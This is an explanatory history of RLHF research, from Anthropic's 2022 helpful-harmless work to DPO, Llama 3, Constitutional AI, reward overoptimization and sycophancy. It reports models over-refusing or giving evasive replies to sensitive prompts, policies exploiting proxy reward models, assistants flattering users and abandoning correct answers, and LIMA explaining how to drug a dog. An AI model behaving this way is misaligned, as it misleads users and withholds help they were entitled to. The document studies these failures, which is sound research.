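Anthropic took up the question of refusals, which OpenAI had postponed. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on open-ended conversation. A worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers started from a model they had trained to behave as if every prompt began with a set of sample conversations, and they used no human-written demonstrations.

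OpenAI had written long instructions for its workers, but Bai and colleagues mostly let theirs decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality and variety of their conversations and didn't check their choices between replies. When the researchers later compared some of those choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which suggests that they did little fact-checking.

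The reward model seems to have averaged out some of this noise. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained only on the workers' choices.

The company collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then chose the *more* harmful of its two replies. The researchers reversed these choices for training. The two goals often conflicted, because the most helpful answer to a request for help with a robbery is also the most harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance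 at predicting which was more helpful.

Training one reward model on both sets largely solved this problem, especially for large models, but some early versions of the policy then scored well by giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. To refuse, the model only has to recognise a risky request, while being helpful is difficult and open-ended, so the policy reached very high harmlessness scores long before it was as helpful as it could be.

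The data collection method made this worse. Because workers always continued with the more harmful reply, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few good responses to a difficult user. The model had little chance to learn what the researchers call "hostage negotiation", which means explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. As a partial fix, the researchers used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advise others to have workers choose the better reply instead. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human comparisons only for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness.

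Earlier researchers had run into problems both when they collected all the comparisons at the start and when they collected them continuously. Bai and colleagues settled on roughly weekly rounds, which they ran for about five weeks. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, let workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on everything. To keep the replies varied, they often let workers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

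To test whether the fresh data was better and not just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of replies from the starting model. The second used equal parts of those comparisons, comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports training on comparisons of better replies, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of picking the best of several. The workers had probably also become better at the job during the project. The benefit may shrink as models improve, because good replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for the oldest data and 67% for the newest.

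The effect of RLHF on benchmark scores depended on model size. Small models got worse across a wide range of tests, much as OpenAI's had. But Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly every test when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given some. Bai and colleagues conclude that alignment training does essentially no harm to the performance of large models, and warn that studying only small ones could mislead researchers.

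That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, since plain RLHF had worsened GPT-3's performance at 175 billion parameters. The two groups mostly used different benchmarks, and Anthropic didn't report the reading and translation tests on which OpenAI saw the largest losses. But both used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's declined without pretraining updates. Most of that decline was already present in OpenAI's SFT model, so it may be partly due to the demonstrations, which Anthropic didn't use, but neither group ran an experiment that could settle this.

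### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in a short post when it released the chatbot. The company started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with changes to the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

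To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had the trainers chat with the bot. It picked some of the bot's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times. Because these comparisons came from conversations, ChatGPT's data was closer to Anthropic's than InstructGPT's had been.

OpenAI didn't disclose the number of trainers, the amount of data or the size of the model for ChatGPT, and it published no comparison of the training stages like the one for InstructGPT. It credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output. OpenAI also acknowledged that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because they reflect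 what the trainer knows, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. ChatGPT was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Raters' preferences can also cause worse problems, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Safety work or product work

The researchers behind RLHF had described it as a step towards safe AI, and it had now helped to produce a popular product. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. That month Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, defended his part in the work. He had led the OpenAI team that developed RLHF for language models until he left the company at the start of 2021.

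Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argues that it is hard to work on the difficult problems of alignment until someone has implemented the basic solution. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having models debate in front of a human judge, also depend on learning a reward from human judgements. Researchers can also learn more about whether RLHF leads to deception or other dangers by building such systems than by reasoning about them.

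Christiano considers the objection that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up progress towards dangerous systems. He replies that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, since imitation works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He adds that holding it back might have left the public unaware of what models could do and made the eventual shock more abrupt. In a footnote added much later, he guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

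A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver found this baffling. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He doubted that RLHF would have arrived soon without the safety researchers, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees.

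Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Oliver said this was probably their main point of disagreement. He thought that such conversations would be much harder to produce, and that imitation would give developers less control over what a chatbot says about controversial subjects.

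Both sides offered weak evidence. Christiano said he had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the second with PPO, as commenters on the post noted, but it had trained the first to imitate responses that people had rated highly. Both had therefore benefited from human judgement, and the underlying models may have differed too. Oliver argued that aggressive behaviour had made Microsoft's Bing chatbot commercially unviable, but he relied on another person's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

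InstructGPT provides a better test, and its result counts somewhat against Christiano's view, because a model that beats its imitation-trained counterpart 73% of the time is more than slightly better. But that counterpart had learned from short answers to single prompts, and Christiano was talking about a large set of good conversations, which nobody in the debate had tried training on.

Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the size of the harm than their tone suggests. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed eight to sixteen, and worried more about the number of companies now competing. These guesses are hard to check, because nobody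 can observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

The measured benefits of InstructGPT fit the commercial reading better. Raters found it far more useful than GPT-3, but its output was only modestly less toxic, and only when the user asked for that. Anthropic made more progress on harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues also present their models as more "user-friendly and deployable". Christiano's case, however, depends mainly on whether RLHF helped researchers reach the harder problems, rather than on how safe the models of 2022 were. He accepts that further work on RLHF is not automatically good for safety. One of the kinds of research he most wanted to see was training models to give correct answers when the people overseeing them can't easily judge the result.

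## 2023–2024: Demonstrations, comparisons or AI feedback

Christiano's guess that imitating good answers would work nearly as well as RLHF soon got a partial test. In May 2023, researchers from Meta and several universities reported that they had turned a base model into a respectable assistant with 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. Two months later, another group at Meta explained why it had stopped buying demonstrations and focused on comparisons. By mid-2024, Meta was training mostly on answers its own models had written. Anthropic had already used a model to make some of its comparisons.

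### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples using only the SFT loss. They took 600 examples from wikiHow, which publishes how-to articles, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Another 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum, and 50 came from a public collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the answers for the other 200 themselves.

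LIMA aimed for varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. It kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any that used the first person or mentioned other answers. The Reddit posts were picked by hand because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. The small number of examples is a little misleading, since many of them were long. The answers total nearly 700,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations.

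Zhou and colleagues tested what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA that the researchers trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. The result against text-davinci-003 fits Christiano's view, but the two systems had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate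 the effect of RLHF.

In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to sixteen times as many examples did not improve the grades.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is a small experiment with conversations. LIMA had been trained only on single questions and answers, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 sample conversations to the training set. The share of replies they judged excellent rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed.

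Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Its training data included only 13 examples of declining a request, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user described a plan to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

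### Copying a stronger model

The LIMA comparison measured which answers crowd workers liked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much such ratings can miss. They studied training on the answers of another company's chatbot as a cheap substitute for human demonstrations. They collected about 50,000 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had shared online, and tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers from other public sources. They then fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on these. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

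The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Additional training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad collection made the models sound more like ChatGPT but answer factual questions less accurately. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training also wrote one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. Asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lack expertise or are short of time can easily miss such errors.

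These results support the part of the hypothesis about knowledge, since training on a broad set of another model's answers added none. They also weaken the evidence for LIMA, which looked close to commercial models on the same kind of ratings. The narrow training set did help, but the test counts only exact matches, so some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words rather than from gaining knowledge.

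Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. They also warned that demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know may teach it to guess. OpenAI had seen a similar problem with ChatGPT, whose trainers wrote answers based on their own knowledge.

### Llama 2 and a million comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next family of models, supports Zhou and colleagues' view of demonstrations. The researchers replaced millions of examples from public datasets with a few thousand better ones from paid annotators, and their results improved. They stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. Data from different vendors led to markedly different results, so the researchers checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the model's own answers were often as good as the human ones. They decided to spend more of the annotators'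 time on comparisons.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had about 5,600 and the last about 249,000, as Meta added annotators and they got faster. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each.

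The four-point scale gave Meta some information about the strength of preferences, which a simple choice lacks. The researchers used it by adding a margin m to the reward-model loss:

loss = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss without a margin is 0.31. If the annotator called the chosen response significantly better and m is 1, the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The smaller of the two sets of margins that Meta tried raised the helpfulness reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

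The researchers produced five successive RLHF versions, mostly using *rejection sampling*, a simpler method than PPO. The latest model wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on that answer as if it were a demonstration. They added PPO only after the fourth version. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this.

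Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2's chat model above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety from its third version on. Since a model trained against a reward model should do well on it, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters also compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning tasks. Llama 2 won 36% and tied 31.5%, so the two were roughly level. Meta had given ChatGPT the same cautious background instructions as its own model, and without them Llama 2's win rate rose to 44%.

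Many of the researchers had initially preferred demonstrations, because each one carries more information. They give two reasons for changing their minds. First, even skilled annotators write very differently, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers too. People vary less when they choose between answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores. Second, imitation limits a model to the skill of its best annotators, but a model in training sometimes writes things that none of them would have thought of. People can still recognise a better answer even if they couldn't have written it.

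Leike and colleagues had made the same assumption about judging and producing in 2018, and Meta now offered a commercial model as evidence for it. That evidence is fairly weak, though. The researchers show that the worst answers disappeared over successive versions, but they measured this with their own reward model. They also didn't train a comparison model by spending the same money on better demonstrations. The argument holds only as long as the judge can tell which answer is better, and Gudibande and colleagues had just shown crowd workers preferring confident errors.

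Comparisons also became less informative as the models improved. Annotators increasingly rated the chosen answer as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices between clearly different answers but only 54.7% of these close ones, where random guessing would get 50%. Still, its accuracy was rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting it.

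### How a data contract runs

Few organisations could buy data on this scale. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that human data for fine-tuning a leading model costs $10 million or more. His account of the trade draws partly on his experience as a buyer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Finding a supplier depends partly on the buyer's reputation, because data companies like to have well-known customers. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. After signing a contract, the buyer and supplier agree on detailed written instructions for the annotators, including priorities and rules for awkward cases. The default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Buyers who need mathematics or code may have to book annotators weeks ahead.

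The supplier then delivers data in weekly batches. When Hugging Face bought comparisons of its own models' answers, delivery took six weeks. The team planned to use the first weeks to adjust the instructions and hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. But the team wasn't ready to make good use of the data, and it couldn't simply pause, because data companies schedule their workers much as AI companies schedule their computers. It paid people to compare answers from models it had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that doesn't contribute to their final models.

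Lambert divides the human work into writing answers, comparing them and evaluating finished models. After Llama 3.1, he concluded that the market for written answers was already shrinking for leading developers, because the best models had become more reliable than people on all but the most specialised subjects. Thomas Scialom, who helped lead Meta's post-training, had said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than written answers. Lambert calls this a generalisation, since developers still needed people to write answers when adding abilities in new and difficult fields. Basic instructions were fairly cheap, while a single scientific report was extremely expensive.

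He also mentions that buyers can't easily tell whether an annotator has used a chatbot to write a supposedly human answer. Some may therefore prefer to use a model openly, which is cheaper and may carry less legal risk.

### Removing the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) gave developers a way to train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running PPO. It begins with the usual RLHF objective, the average score minus β times the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

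π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.1 more than another, its probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the other.

Nobody can calculate this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But one can rearrange the equation to get the score:

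r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the ideal policy π* with the policy under training, π, gives

DPO loss = − log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 1%, and training raises the chosen one to 2% and lowers the rejected one to 0.5%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

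The loss would also be 0.63 if the chosen response fell to 0.8% and the rejected one fell to 0.2%, since only the ratio between them matters. DPO can therefore make a good response less likely, as long as it reduces the bad one's probability by a larger factor. When Meta used DPO for Llama 3, it added a small amount of the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses, partly to prevent this. It also excluded the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly when these tokens were included.

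DPO still needs the same comparisons and assumes that they fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters favour long answers, a model trained with DPO will learn to write them. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so developers need fresh comparisons as the policy's answers change. For this reason, Meta mostly used its most recent batches. It found that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests.

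### Llama 3 and answers written by models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far. The best available model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked one for fine-tuning. Meta used a reward model for this selection even though DPO, the next training step, does not require one.

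After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could now improve it, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. This gave the reward model three ranked answers, with the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. An edit combines the advantages of a demonstration and a comparison, since the annotator adds something that neither answer contained but writes only the parts that the model got wrong.

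Meta says that models produced most of its post-training data and that it used only small amounts of human-curated demonstrations. People still seem to have been most useful for general English, which made up 82% of the comparisons but only 53% of the fine-tuning examples. Code, reasoning, tool use and exam-style questions made up about 44% of the fine-tuning examples, and annotators contributed much less to these. For very long documents, Meta relied mainly on model-written examples because it considered reading tens of thousands of words too tedious for annotators.

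Smaller Llama models improved when trained on a larger one's answers, but the largest model gained nothing from training on its own programming solutions and sometimes got worse. Meta solved this by running the code and keeping only the solutions that passed its checks. The researchers also used simple rules to remove other faults from the model-written data, such as too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies.

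Meta also addressed the problem of demonstrations that teach a model to guess. It aimed to teach Llama 3 to "know what it knows" rather than teach it new facts. The researchers had the model write questions about passages from its pretraining data, answer them several times without the passage, and then check the answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal, which became the training example. Much like Zhou and colleagues, Meta treated post-training as a way to bring out what a model already knows, though it needed far more than 1,000 examples.

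For tools such as web search, Meta used more human judgement. A single task might need several searches or calculations, so annotators compared individual messages and edited one if both had serious problems. Meta first taught the model the basics with machine-written examples so that annotators would have fewer mistakes to correct.

### A written constitution in place of some raters

Meta's models wrote answers, but people still made the comparisons used to train its reward models. Anthropic had already automated part of that job in *Constitutional AI*. For Anthropic's earlier assistant, workers had chosen the more harmful of two replies, and training on those choices had made the assistant evasive. The new method replaced the choices with a list of short written principles.

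The researchers start with a model already trained on people's comparisons to be helpful, but not harmless, and give it a provocative request. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's answer recommends an app. The researchers then show the model one of the principles and ask it to criticise its answer. The resulting criticism is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They ask the model to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, and the new version advises the user against the idea. They repeat the criticism and rewriting with different principles, then fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

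In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each provocative request. Another model reads both answers and a principle, then judges which answer is better. The researchers use the probabilities it gives to the letters A and B as the label. If it gives A 80%, the reward model learns to prefer A with about 80% probability, whereas a single human choice would count as 100%. They combine these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, train one reward model on both, and then use it for reinforcement learning as usual.

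This process removes people's judgements about which reply is more harmful but keeps their comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote many of the provocative requests, the principles and the examples that show the model how to criticise an answer. Human raters found the finished system less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models, and it tended to explain its objections instead of avoiding the subject. AI feedback therefore reduced the evasiveness that the earlier data had caused.

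The principles also make it easier to see what the developer wants, since anyone can read a short list, while the standard behind 44,000 human choices is hard to reconstruct. But the researchers chose the principles fairly informally, so using them didn't settle whose values the model should follow. The judging model also has to interpret words like "harmful", which it learned to do from human text.

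### How well AI labels match human ones

Researchers soon used models to judge helpfulness too, mainly because human comparisons are expensive. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists two large public datasets built this way. UltraFeedback uses judgements from GPT-4, and Open-Hermes-Preferences contains about a million machine-made comparisons. WebGPT, an earlier dataset of human comparisons, has about 20,000.

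Early measurements suggested that GPT-4 was a good substitute for human judges. Zhou and colleagues compared their own judgments of 50 pairs of answers with those of crowd workers and GPT-4, giving half a point when only one of two judges declared a tie. Two crowd workers agreed 82% of the time and two researchers 78%. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time and with the researchers 79%. With only 50 pairs, a gap of four percentage points is a difference of two points in the raw score, so this test is too small to show whether GPT-4 agrees with people less often than they agree with each other.

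Meta's figures are much lower. When GPT-4 chose between pairs of Llama 2 answers, it matched the annotators' helpfulness choices 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own reward model. The reward model did better partly because it was trained on the same annotators' choices, while GPT-4 was given only a one-line request to pick the best answer. Meta's pairs were also harder to judge because many came from close versions of one model, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared answers from very different models. Agreement rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers were.

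Human and AI judges can agree closely and both be wrong. In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, GPT-4 and the crowd workers gave much the same verdicts, and both rated highly answers that imitated ChatGPT's style but lacked its accuracy. Replacing the workers with GPT-4 would have saved money but repeated their mistake. Newer models are probably better at spotting factual errors, but comparing their judgements with those of untrained raters wouldn't show this improvement.

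Lambert's 2026 textbook offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. The rule seems to understate the bias of human raters, who share a liking for long and confident answers. Its claim that AI data has little noise fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that GPT-4 almost always agreed with itself. A developer can reduce noise by collecting more labels, but more labels from the same judge won't remove its bias. When Meta filtered data for Llama 3, scores from the reward model often differed from ratings that Meta got by prompting Llama directly. Meta kept the examples that either method rated highly, because this found more of the good ones than either method alone.

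## 2022–2025: What goes wrong when raters' approval is the target

Training on comparisons can go wrong because the reward model predicts the raters' preferences badly, or because the raters prefer a worse answer. More comparisons and larger reward models improve the predictions but don't correct the raters' mistakes. Researchers measured both problems between 2022 and 2025, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users.

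### The point where optimisation starts to hurt

Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse when they optimised too hard against a reward model, but charting the effect in detail would have taken a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy's responses against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

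They did this with PPO and also with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the proxy picks the best of n responses, as in rejection sampling, but no fine-tuning follows. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score was still rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β · d)

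reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β · log d)

The starting policy scores zero. A large α means quality improves quickly at first, and a large β means the gains soon run out. The researchers estimated both numbers from their results.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the gold score is α²/4β = 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a d of 2 (a KL divergence of 4) means picking the best of about 147 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, about the same as picking the best of six.

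Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the new scores well.

### What moves the peak

Some of the gap between the two scores is due to noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, picking the top-scoring response selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. When quality and error are both normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises in this case, so this kind of noise can't explain why it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the comparisons, for which the proxy's scores are unreliable.

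Larger reward models delay the fall. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was almost the same for reward models of every size, but β was smaller for larger ones, so the peak came later and was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the reward model substantially, while training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve it.

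*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reports that the quality developers can reach grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence they allow from the starting model. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons raise this limit, and they raise it slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41%.

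Gao and colleagues found no measurable difference in gold score between policies trained with and without the widely used KL penalty when they compared them at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further, but stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh comparisons look more promising. If developers split the distance d evenly over k rounds and fit a new reward model in each, the fitted curve implies that the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. The researchers calculated this gain but did not test it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round. That assumption may be optimistic, since Anthropic's reward model predicted choices less accurately in its newest data than in its oldest.

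All these remedies bring the reward model closer to whatever produces the labels, which in these experiments was another model. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 responses. Among 100, it ranked a muddled sentence about a tornado highest, scoring it almost four times as high as the sponge, while the gold model scored it much lower. Among 30,000, the proxy's top choice described a pothole, and the gold model scored that slightly above the sponge. One riddle proves little, but a policy trained perfectly on the gold model's labels would also have learned to say "pothole". The researchers acknowledge that their method can't measure the gap between the labels and what people want.

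### Long and confident answers

If the longer answers in a set of comparisons are usually better, perhaps because they are more informative, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, even though the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

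In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers rated longer answers more highly, but only until the answers became repetitive.

Developers can correct for length directly, but this doesn't solve the wider problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction on methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. The correction didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy may have found other features to exploit. The study also found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as a proxy for true quality, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

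Confident wording is harder to correct for because it affects whether raters notice mistakes. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score answers from 1 to 5 and another group check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the workers. They checked some of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the workers':

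| Style of answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers had the order exactly backwards. Cautious answers contained the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles and knew what they were testing, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the workers missed so many errors in assertive answers that small biases in the researchers' checks could hardly explain the difference.

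Workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Few people can look up every claim in two answers in that time.

Clearer instructions help somewhat. When workers checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, the score reflected those errors more closely. But this works only for errors that the workers find, and assertive wording made people miss errors even when their only task was to look for them.

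RLHF may make models more assertive, but this is less certain. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained on many comparisons, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Agreement and truth

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it and criticised it more if the user claimed not to. They often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also accepted users' claims that the wrong poet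 had written a poem, such as Sylvia Plath for John Donne's "Song", even when they could name the real author if asked.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's views. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

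Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to choose the more truthful reply, so the comparisons rewarded both agreement and truth, even though the two can conflict.

The researchers tested this with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

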